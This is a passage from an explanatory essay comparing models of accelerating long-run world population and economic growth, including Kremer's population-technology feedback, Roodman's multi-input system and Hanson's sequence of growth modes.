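Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and economic output, and let the curve oscillate around the hyperbola. The waves get shorter towards the critical date, each lasting a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is one half, there might be crests 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before the date. Such a curve can follow historical surges and slumps that a smooth hyperbola misses, but it needs extra constants for the size, spacing and position of the waves, which would improve the fit to almost any data.

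They put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as the start of the change of regime. Both their range and the 1960 range come from hyperbolic curves fitted to much the same history, but the 1960 range ended in 2032 and theirs starts in 2042, so at least one of them was too narrow.

### The Korotayev group's two equations

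Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built on Kremer's economic model, replacing the single curve with a feedback between population and technology. They measured technology by the surplus S, the output per person above subsistence. In Golosovsky's version, the growth rate of population is proportional to S, because a bigger surplus supports more people, and the growth rate of S is proportional to population, because more people invent more ways to raise the surplus.

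Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and shows that S rises in proportion to N. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which is the simple hyperbola again, now with a mechanism to explain it. Once the surplus is large compared with subsistence, total output is roughly N × S, and so proportional to N². Its growth rate is then proportional to its square root, so B is 1 for population but 0.5 for GWP, the lower of the two values that AI Impacts found in the GWP data. The match is only suggestive, because Golosovsky thinks the basic equations apply only until about 1870, while the surplus was still small.

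The group later added literacy to the model. Literacy spreads as the surplus grows, and it reduces population growth. In this version population levels off while the surplus keeps growing exponentially. Korotayev has since applied similar mathematics to biology. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, attribute a hyperbolic rise in biodiversity to a feedback between the number of species and the complexity of their communities. If the same curve fits both the number of species and the human population, a good fit can't be strong evidence for any particular mechanism.

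### Missing standard errors

Roodman complains that the later papers in this tradition, including those by Kapitza, Korotayev, and Johansen and Sornette, don't describe their fitting methods precisely and evidently don't produce standard errors. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a fitted B of 1 rules out a true value of 0.7, or whether the data can distinguish a singularity in 2050 from one in 2100.

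The 1960 article gave margins of error, but they covered only the scatter of the data around the curve and were valid only if the curve had the right form. The forecast date failed because population stopped following the curve.

### Population and output after the 1960s

The failure counts against every hyperbolic model of population, whatever its singularity date, because no choice of constants lets a hyperbola's growth rate fall as population rises. Since the early 1960s world population has grown from about 3 billion to 8.3 billion while its growth rate has fallen by more than half, mainly because people have fewer children. The curve may still describe earlier centuries reasonably well. In Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen concluded that von Foerster and Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, were both right about the past but wrong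 about the future.

Output could still grow hyperbolically despite this, because income per person can rise when population doesn't. But in the Korotayev group's model with literacy, the growth rate of the surplus depends on the number of people, so once population stops growing, that rate stops rising. Output could then keep accelerating only if something other than population growth raised the rate. The figures Golosovsky uses, which run to the early 2000s, show no sign of that. In them, growth in the surplus per person peaks at about 4% a year in the 1960s, at the same time as population growth, and then declines.

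## Why would growth speed up as the economy gets larger?

Economists explain the acceleration by a feedback between population and technology. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The Korotayev group later borrowed this explanation.

The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, and that everyone can benefit from what they discover. Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that crowding forces people to adopt more productive ways of farming. If hardship drives invention, as her account suggests, people should invent less as their incomes rise. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, sides with Kuznets because income and the pace of invention have risen together for most of history.

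In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, population and technology reinforce each other. Technology improves faster when there are more people, and population grows faster when output per person is higher. Kremer built on this model but changed how strongly population affects technology. In Lee's equations, as Roodman presents them, each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's it doubles that rate. So Lee's model produces a double exponential, which is finite at every date, while Kremer's produces a hyperbola, which is not. The feedback between population and technology therefore doesn't imply a singularity by itself, because the result also depends on how much a larger population speeds up technology.

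### Ideas that everyone can use

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the same plough design, for example, even though only one at a time can use a particular plough. Developing an invention costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use it.

If an economy doubles its workers, tools and land, it can run a second copy of itself, so output doubles without any new ideas. If its technology also becomes twice as good, output doubles again, to four times the original level. Doubling all the inputs, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the long acceleration of GWP to these increasing returns, in an economy where higher output led to more labour, more capital and better technology.

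Land is the exception, since the world can't double it. Growth accelerates only if better ideas more than make up for the crowding.

### Kremer's model

Kremer starts with an economy that produces output from technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker has less land to work with. Income per person is output divided by p, or A × p^(α−1). In a Malthusian economy, population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Kremer's simplest version assumes that this happens at once, so income always equals a fixed level m:

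A × p^(α−1) = m

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the power 1/(1−α) is 3. Technology that is twice as good then supports eight times as many people, and a 1% improvement supports about 3% more. In general,

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1−α)

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that inventions improve technology by a percentage of its current level. If g is research productivity per person,

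growth rate of technology = g × p

Combining the last two equations gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α)

This is the growth equation with B = 1. Grinin and colleagues illustrate it with a population that rises from 10 million to 100 million. Ten times as many inventors make the growth rate ten times as high, and that rate applies to ten times as many people, so the population gains a hundred times as many people each year.

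The assumption about subsistence broadly fits the historical record. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, writes that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew enormously. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state a slightly weaker form of the Malthusian hypothesis, in which better technology makes people richer, but only for a while.

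Kremer's fuller version allows for this delay by having population grow faster only when income is further above subsistence. As technology improves faster, population can keep pace only if income is higher, so income rises slowly. Eventually it reaches a level above which richer people have fewer children. Population growth then slows and no longer keeps pace with technology, and income per person rises much faster. The fuller version therefore includes a demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that follows rising income and education, and it departs from the hyperbola at that point.

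One objection is that some of the most populous countries, such as China and India, were poor and produced little research. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, in which case a baby boom could slow technological progress by making everyone poorer. But with land's share of output at one-third, this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income. The long-run argument also avoids this problem, because population in a Malthusian economy grows when technology improves, so there are more inventors and they are no poorer than before.

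### Easier and harder ideas

In the simple model, an inventor raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Kremer relaxes this using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

technology added per year = g × p^λ × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect new ones. (Here it applies only to technology, whereas Sandberg's φ in the first section applied to the whole growing quantity.) When φ is 1, the equation is the same as before. When φ is 0, each inventor adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. When φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, so even the absolute amount each inventor adds gets smaller. The exponent λ is above 1 if people in larger populations learn from each other and specialise, and below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

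With income at subsistence, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Substituting that into the equation gives the scale exponent for population:

B = λ − (1−α) × (1−φ)

The table uses an α of 2/3 and a λ of 1.

| φ | B | Population growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | simple hyperbola |
| 0 | 0.67 | hyperbolic |
| −1 | 0.33 | hyperbolic |
| −2 | 0 | exponential |
| −3 | −0.33 | slows as population rises |

Growth can still accelerate when ideas get much harder to find, because each improvement in technology also supports a larger population, which includes more inventors. At a φ of −2, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard but also supports eight times as many people, so the growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates at any φ above −2. If the model also includes capital and land's share falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to −9. Modern evidence that ideas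 are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out acceleration in an economy where population still responds to output.

If population had no effect on technological growth (λ = 0), φ would have to be about 4 to produce a B of 1, and each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer notes that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without anything like an eightfold rise in its growth rate. He concedes that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then fallen below 1, but finds this less plausible than a model in which research requires people. He combines the historical pattern with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population to get a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2.

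### The test on world population

Kremer tested the model on the population series described earlier. For each of 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. There should be no such relationship if technology improved independently of population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if growth is proportional to population.

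He then estimated the exponent instead of assuming it was 1:

| Data up to | Intervals weighted by length? | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | yes | 1.03 | 0.081 |
| 1960 | yes | 1.22 | 0.112 |
| 1980 | no | 1.43 | 0.122 |
| 1960 | no | 0.91 | 0.097 |

Roodman cites the 1.22 estimate, which leaves out the years when population growth was levelling off. All four estimates are many standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence against constant exponential growth. The exact value of B is much less certain, since the estimates differ by more than their standard errors suggest. Kremer himself says to take them with a grain of salt. They also aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' range of 0.5 to 0.75, which is for GWP.

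Random errors in the population figures probably don't explain Kremer's finding that larger populations grew faster. When an estimate is too low, the growth that follows it looks too fast, so random errors would make small populations appear to grow quickly. Errors that come from the compilers' beliefs about the shape of the curve are harder to rule out.

Roodman criticises Kremer's regression for treating each interval's shock as if it were added at the end, when a plague early in a century affects growth for the rest of that century. To see how much this matters, he simulated 10,000 histories of GWP with a known B and applied the same kind of regression to each. The results suggest that Kremer's approach is imprecise but not badly biased. The estimates were on average 0.019 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's own method. He generated the histories from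 his own model, however, so his method was bound to do well.

A bigger problem is that the regression can't show that population caused growth to speed up. Kremer reports that a variable growing exponentially with time, at the right rate, can replace population as the explanation. A growth rate that rises exponentially with time gives the double exponential, which has no singularity, so his data don't clearly distinguish a curve with a singularity from one without. He argues that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period, whereas theory gives a reason to expect population to have an effect. Grinin and colleagues note that he never directly tested the assumption that more people produce more inventions, but they say their own test supported it.

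### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test comes closer to an experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster technologically.

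Kremer found that the larger regions had more advanced technology in 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia came third, with a population that lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came last, and its people lacked even some mainland Australian tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer also mentions Flinders Island, near Tasmania, where the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

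He then calculated the population density his model implies for each region. He chose the strength of the loop to match the Old World, so only the other three regions test the model.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

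The model correctly implies that population density hardly changed in Australia and Tasmania. But density in the Americas was more than six times what the model implies. Kremer can raise the model's figure for the Americas to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

The fit to the Old World also requires a loop about six times as strong as the one in his regressions, and implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500. In his own data, world population grew by 0.25% a year over the following century. By the rule for time left, a population growing at 1.4% a year with a B of 1 is about 73 years from infinity. The ranking of the regions is therefore better evidence for the model than the calculated densities.

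Even the ranking is weak evidence, because there are only four cases. The figure of 1 in 24 assumes that every order was equally likely, but the regions differed in much more than size. More than half of Australia is desert, for example. A larger landmass probably also has more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, which would give it an advantage in farming regardless of how many inventors it had.

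The Tasmanian case is also disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including canoes and clothes. The same paper reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people learned from a single predecessor, possibly because information from several was too much to remember. But making paper planes in a laboratory is very different from developing agriculture over thousands of years.

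Studies of small societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compares 40 groups and finds that larger ones had more types of tools and more complex toolkits. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that Mark Collard and colleagues found a different pattern among hunter-gatherers in North America. The risk of running out of food explained their toolkits better than population did, with richer toolkits in riskier places. This seems closer to Boserup's argument about hardship than to Kuznets's about geniuses, and it matters here because hunter-gatherers are the only people in Kremer's data for most of the million years it covers.

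### One population of inventors?

Kremer's regression treats the world as one population, although most people before modern times knew nothing of what distant societies had invented. He argues that even slow diffusion is enough over the long periods he studies. The use of fire, iron tools and domesticated dogs all had time to spread. The effect of a delay depends on how long an idea takes to spread compared with how long population takes to grow. A thousand-year delay matters little if population takes several thousand years to double, but a great deal if it doubles in a century.

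Leaving out the isolated continents would hardly change the number of inventors, because the Old World had about 97% of the world's people in Kremer's figures for 1500. The more serious doubt is how much contact there was within the Old World, for example between Europe and China or across the Sahara.

Under Kremer's equation, four regions of equal size that never exchanged ideas would each grow only a quarter as fast as they would if connected. The loss may be greater still, because inventors combine existing ideas. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models how many tools a population can sustain. For some kinds of invention, the number rises with the square of the population's size, and for tools that combine others, it rises with the fourth power. Doubling a population would then give it four times as many tools of the first kind and sixteen times as many combinations. Two separate populations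 of the original size would together have only twice as many of each, even if they never invented the same thing.

*Rise of the war machines* tests this on military technology in preindustrial societies over almost 10,000 years. World population and the connections between regions were both strong predictors of change, along with enabling technologies such as iron-working and horse riding. The population of the individual state played no major role. This supports Kremer's decision to use world population, at least for weapons, which rulers had an urgent reason to copy. But if connections between regions had a separate effect, a model based only on population omits a relevant factor.

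Kremer's regressions for single regions can't show whether each region relied on its own inventors or shared ideas with the others. An extra billion people goes with 1.55 percentage points more growth in Europe, 1.21 in China and 4.08 in India, compared with 0.52 for the world. The regional figures would be higher than the world figure if each region relied on its own inventors, but also if ideas were shared, because a rise in one region's population would usually go with a larger rise in the world's.

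Most plausibly, the world gradually became one population of inventors. If so, the number of people who could share ideas grew faster than the population, and some of the acceleration that Kremer attributes to population came from better contact. His B would then overestimate the effect of population alone. Better contact is also a limited source of growth, since it can't improve further once everyone is connected.

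### When every input responds to output

Roodman extends the loop to any number of inputs. In his main example, output depends on technology, capital, population and human capital (people's skills and education), with natural resources fixed. Society reinvests part of its output in each of the other four inputs, but also loses some of each at a constant rate, as when machines break down or people die.

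The version with a single input shows the basic behaviour. It is the growth equation with a constant rate of loss d:

growth rate = s × y^B − d

If B is above 0, there is one size of economy at which reinvestment exactly balances the losses. A slightly smaller economy shrinks, which reduces its reinvestment and makes it shrink further. A slightly larger one grows slowly at first, then faster and faster until it reaches infinity, without ever settling into steady growth.

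With several inputs, growth can stay steady only if the model's parameters happen to have exactly the right values. In Roodman's example, capital, population and human capital would have to grow as fast as output on average. Their exponents add up to 0.9, so they would supply nine-tenths of output growth, and technology would have to grow one-tenth as fast as output to supply the rest. But Roodman sets φ at −0.5, and at that value technology's own growth stays steady only if technology grows two-thirds as fast as output. Both conditions can hold only if nothing grows at all. They would be compatible with growth if φ were exactly −9, the same threshold as in Kremer's model with a land share of 0.1. At any higher value, the economy eventually either decays or explodes.

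Tiny differences in starting values can determine whether the economy explodes or never takes off. Roodman ran two simulations in which population started at 1 and the other inputs started at either 0.03117 or 0.03107. With the higher value, the economy barely changed for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, while with the lower value it never took off. He chose the higher value to get that date, so the timing isn't evidence for the model. When the economy explodes, all the inputs explode together, and as they approach that moment each nearly follows the single growth equation. This is one of his reasons for describing GWP with one equation instead of estimating the whole system.

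Standard growth models avoid this instability by assuming that some inputs don't respond to output. In the Solow-Swan model, the usual starting point in textbooks, the number of workers and the level of technology each grow at a constant rate set outside the model. Capital does respond to output, but each extra machine adds less than the last, so output eventually grows at a rate set by the growth of workers and technology. Roodman argues that growth is steady in such models because economists assumed it would be.

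That makes acceleration easier to explain than steady growth, but not inevitable. Roodman's result requires every input except natural resources to respond to output, and higher output no longer speeds up population growth. Davidson dates this change to the late nineteenth century, when people in the richest economies began to have fewer children as output rose. Capital and technology still responded to output, but those two alone did not have increasing returns, so Davidson asks whether machines could do the work of additional people.

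## How does the sequence-of-exponentials model work?

Steady growth almost never happens in Roodman's system. Hanson instead assumes that an economy normally grows at a constant rate, and tries to explain why that rate has occasionally jumped. He wrote his paper in 1998 and revised it several times in 2000, and the results differ slightly between versions.

### Adding up exponentials

In the May 2000 version, Hanson fitted his curves to 54 estimates of world product between two million BCE and 2000. He measured output by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence, so the series starts at about ten thousand people. Only two of the estimates, taken from genetic data and from Weiss, are for dates before 10,000 BCE, so the growth rate of his hunting era depends on very few observations.

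His simpler model adds several exponentials together:

output = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t) + …

Each term works like a separate economy with a starting size a and a growth rate g. The growth rate of the total is the average of these rates, weighted by each term's share of output. Suppose farming makes up 99% of output and grows at 0.08% a year, while a new sector makes up the other 1% and grows at 4.6%. The whole economy then grows at 0.13% a year. About a century later, with each sector's growth rate unchanged, the new sector has caught up with farming and the whole economy grows at about 2.3% a year.

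Hanson used four exponential terms because three fit visibly worse. Three of the four correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other doubles every 58 years and is the largest term from 1730 to 1903, but it doesn't match any familiar era. Hanson thought it only served to slow the transition to industry. In a sum of exponentials, a much faster sector takes a little over six of its own doubling times to grow from a tenth of output to nine-tenths. For an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years, that is less than a century. World growth sped up over a much longer period, and the 58-year term lets the model match that slower transition.

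### Sharp and gradual transitions

To get rid of the extra term, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. The growth rate is again a weighted average of the two modes' rates, but the weight on the new mode is now

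w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum and w is the new mode's share of output. If a is very large, output simply equals whichever mode is larger, so the growth rate switches at once. As a gets close to zero, w stays near one half for a very long time and the transition becomes extremely slow. (Hanson writes that at zero the formula becomes x × y, so that the growth rates add up. In fact they average out, but this doesn't affect his results.)

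Hanson interprets a power above 1 to mean that the two modes are substitutes, and a power below 1 to mean that they are complements. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques often improved farming.

These are his results in the May 2000 version:

| Model | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Becomes the largest part | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output | Power a |
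|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 148 | 8.7 | – |
| Sum | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 267 | 7.5 | – |
| Sum | No clear meaning | 58 | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 | – |
| Sum | Industry | 15 | 1903 | 4 | over 6.3 | – |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 152 | 8.9 | – |
| CES | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 144 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

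The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains. Hanson estimated from the fossil record that the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, about 16 doublings in all. He included this mode for comparison and conceded that it isn't obviously a kind of economic growth.

The two powers give very different transitions. The weight on farming rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of the time output took to double under hunting. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, nearly half of farming's doubling time, but would have taken only 40 years with a power of 1.

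In the December 2000 version, Hanson kept both models and the same interpretation of the two transitions. He added to the abstract that each mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred. He also shortened the forecast doubling time for the next mode from weeks to days, but called the evidence for it weak. In the May version, he found it hard to avoid concluding that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but the later wording, as quoted in *a note on historical economic growth*, is "could see".

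### How good is the fit?

Hanson fitted the logarithm of output by least squares, so a given proportional error counts equally at every date. An estimate of half the true output counts as much against a curve in 5000 BCE as in 2000.

In the May 2000 version, Hanson reports an average percentage error of 1.8% for the sum-of-exponentials model and 1.7% for the CES model, against 10% for his best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Both of his models have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has three, so they should fit better even if they are no closer to the truth.

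Hanson doesn't define "average percentage error", and it is probably not a percentage of output. His curves always rise, but world population fell in the fourteenth century, and he notes that the data swing around the sum over periods of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so it would be surprising if the curves stayed within 2% of the data. He may have meant a percentage of the logarithm. If output is enough to support 500 million people, its natural logarithm is 20. An error of 1.8% in the logarithm is 0.36, which makes output about 43% too high, and an error of 10% makes it seven times too high. The hyperbola would still fit worst, but all the fits would be much looser than the percentages suggest. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says that both models' errors are under 2% and smaller than the average uncertainty in the estimates.

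Hanson also tested whether the models could have predicted the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES model predicted only 22-fold growth. The CES model's estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but its estimate of when industry becomes the larger part was about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of timing are less reliable than its estimates of growth rates. The sum's accuracy is impressive, but it depends on the 58-year and 15-year terms, which Hanson had trouble interpreting.

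### Has the industrial era begun?

The model has farming give way to industry in 2020, when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's. This is a strange date. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) quotes an early reader, Hal Finney, who saw 2019 in a draft and at first took it for a typing error. Farming was already a small part of the economy by 2020, so Hanson has to count much of the non-farming economy as part of the old mode.

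The constants in the table imply these growth rates for the world economy:

| Year | Sum | CES model |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 1700 | 0.55% | 0.47% |
| 1800 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Eventually | 4.6% | 11% |

The models give very similar results for the past but different ones for the present. In the sum, growth had nearly finished speeding up by 2000, while in the CES model it was less than halfway to its final rate. Hanson prefers the CES model, and he writes in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a popular version of the argument, that the transition to industry "is not over yet". In both models, growth sped up in every century from 1500 to 2000, so for that period a sequence of exponentials looks much like one accelerating curve.

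So far, growth has not sped up as the CES model implies. The model puts world economic growth at 5% to 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2020, but GWP grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. De Long's adjustment for new goods would add about 0.7 points a year if it continued at its average rate since 1800, bringing growth to only 4.4%.

A rate of 11% also looks too high for the countries that industrialised early. Roodman reports that income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Even with the adjustment for new goods, total growth has averaged far less than 11%. A simpler explanation for the slow transition is that countries industrialised at different times. Even if each country switches quickly, world growth speeds up gradually when some switch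 a century or more after others. A formula that treats the world as one economy can fit this gradual change only with a very small power a, and it then needs a very high final growth rate to match the growth already observed.

In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that in both past transitions the doubling time fell by a factor of more than 150 within a quarter of the old doubling time. For industry, that factor includes a speedup that hasn't happened yet, since the fall from 909 years to the 15 years he gives for the present economy is a factor of about 60.

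Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the new rate before the economy as a whole sped up, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Counts of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He considered this only weak evidence that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The growth rate depends heavily on the measure chosen, so some measure of science was likely to grow at about the right rate.

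### Why growth might come in modes

Many things grow faster than the economy for a while. Hanson points out that they nearly always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, as sales of a new product do when most people who want it have bought it. Very rarely, a fast-growing sector changes the rest of the economy so much that it keeps its growth rate even after becoming the largest part. In his account, only a handful of changes in history have done this, and all the others either mattered little or would have happened at about the same time anyway.

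Farming is the clearest case. People who lived by farming were a small minority at first, but their numbers seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before farming became the larger part of the economy in Hanson's fit. Paul Christiano, who is otherwise sceptical of distinct modes, accepts the argument for farming. In his comments on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he divides food into what people find and what they make. The amount they find hardly grows, so total growth can change abruptly once they make a large share of their food.

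Hanson's simplest explanation for why nobody adopted the faster mode earlier is that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, population density or level of technology. A specialised researcher, for example, can earn a living only if enough people can use and pay for the results. Alternatively, a new mode may need a lucky discovery, and a larger economy makes more attempts. In both versions size affects growth, as it does in a hyperbolic model, but only by making the next jump possible or more likely.

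### From farming to industry

Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) models the move to industry in more detail. Its economy can make the same good in two ways. The "Malthus" technology uses land, labour and capital. The "Solow" technology, named after the Solow-Swan model, uses only labour and capital. Both improve at constant rates, which Hansen and Prescott take as given.

At first the Solow technology isn't productive enough to be worth using, so the economy is Malthusian and living standards stay flat. Because wages stay low, the cost of running a factory hardly changes, while the productivity of a potential factory keeps rising. If factories start out a tenth as productive as they need to be and improve by 0.5% a year, they become profitable after about 460 years. Firms then start using them, and the shortage of land stops holding incomes down. As land becomes less important,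 the economy approaches the steady growth of a standard Solow model.

Hansen and Prescott conclude that this transition is inevitable as long as productivity keeps growing. The structure of the economy doesn't have to change, and no special event has to set off the new growth mode. A technology only has to improve gradually until it is good enough to use. The model's weakness is that it requires the Solow technology to improve for centuries before anyone uses it, but doesn't explain why it would.

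Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory relies less on outside assumptions. A larger population produces faster technological progress, as in Kremer's model. Once progress is fast enough, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. Better-educated people then improve technology faster still. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) describes the three regimes in models of this kind. In the Malthusian regime, growth is slow and income is steady. In the post-Malthusian regime, growth and income both rise. In the modern regime, technology keeps advancing but richer people have fewer children. Roodman considers Galor and Weil's model perhaps the most comprehensive of its type, because it accounts for the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition.

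The theory supports Hanson's model only in part. It produces distinct eras, but the slow rise in population speeds up technological progress even during the Malthusian era, so the growth rate within that era isn't constant. Hansen and Prescott's model is closer to Hanson's, though it covers only one of his transitions.

### How different were the eras?

Garfinkel makes a less formal case for distinct modes, based on how differently societies worked. Nomadic foragers couldn't accumulate much capital, and he thinks human evolution may have driven most of their growth. Farmers increased their total wealth by clearing land, spreading and breeding better crops and animals, and improving their methods through practice. Before industry, production depended on energy from plants and muscles, and goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them. Most people were poor and uneducated,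 many modern legal and financial institutions didn't exist, and organised research played almost no part in growth. He also points out that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with their size, and that growth can surge when a country removes an obstacle such as bad political institutions.

Christiano replies that a long list makes a jump less likely. If seven separate things affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth changes gradually. It jumps only if something makes them change together. Garfinkel answers that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that some of them caused others. He gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England as an example. Expanding trade raised wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Work in trade and manufacturing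 also supported literacy, which helped organised research to develop. This chain of causes is plausible, but Garfinkel admits that such accounts are never entirely satisfying. Coal also mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800.

Even if the eras were distinct, growth within them need not have been exponential. Garfinkel sees no particular reason why the transition to industry should look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world. He thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below some maximum rate. In the economist Philippon's data, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and the amounts change in the late 1600s, the early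 1800s and around 1930. Under that pattern, the growth rate falls during each era and recovers only when the next one begins.

### Roodman's objection

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman says he has seen no simple theory of episodic growth, by which he means one or more differential equations whose solutions speed up in episodes.

Roodman's own paper contains a partial answer. He observes that a sum of exponentials solves a very simple set of equations, although Hanson doesn't mention it:

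dx₁/dt = g₁x₁,  dx₂/dt = g₂x₂,  dx₃/dt = g₃x₃

Output is the sum of the sectors, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. This produces episodes, but every sector has to exist from the beginning. If we project backward from the sizes and doubling times in Hanson's four-term sum, farming would have been too small to support even one person before about 24,000 BCE, and industry before about 1400 CE. The equations make sense only if each sector starts at some later date, and they don't determine that date.

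Hanson's minimum-scale idea gives an equation without this problem:

growth rate = s₁ if y is below Y₁, s₂ if y is between Y₁ and Y₂, and s₃ if y is above Y₂

Here y is output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the output levels at which farming and industry become possible. The solution is exactly a sequence of exponentials. To make the timing random, one can let the yearly chance of discovering the next mode rise with y, instead of using fixed thresholds. But the modeler still has to choose the growth rates and thresholds to match history. Hansen and Prescott improve on this by deriving the transition from a comparison of costs, but they explain only one transition.

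Koppl and colleagues show that one unchanging rule can produce a sudden takeoff without separate growth modes. In their model, people make new goods by modifying a good or by combining up to four existing ones, and each attempt has a small fixed chance of success. Fifty goods allow 230,300 combinations of four, and a hundred goods allow about 3.9 million. The number of goods therefore grows very slowly for millennia and then explodes. But growth doesn't settle at a new steady rate, so the model resembles a very steep hyperbola more than Hanson's sequence. The model also shows that a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise isn't enough evidence for a change of mode.

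Simple equations can describe episodic growth, but none of them explains why there have been three modes or why each was more than a hundred times faster than the last. Holden Karnofsky, in *a note on historical economic growth*, sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed. Hanson's forecast of the next mode depends on such a pattern.

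## How well does hyperbolic growth with random shocks fit the record?

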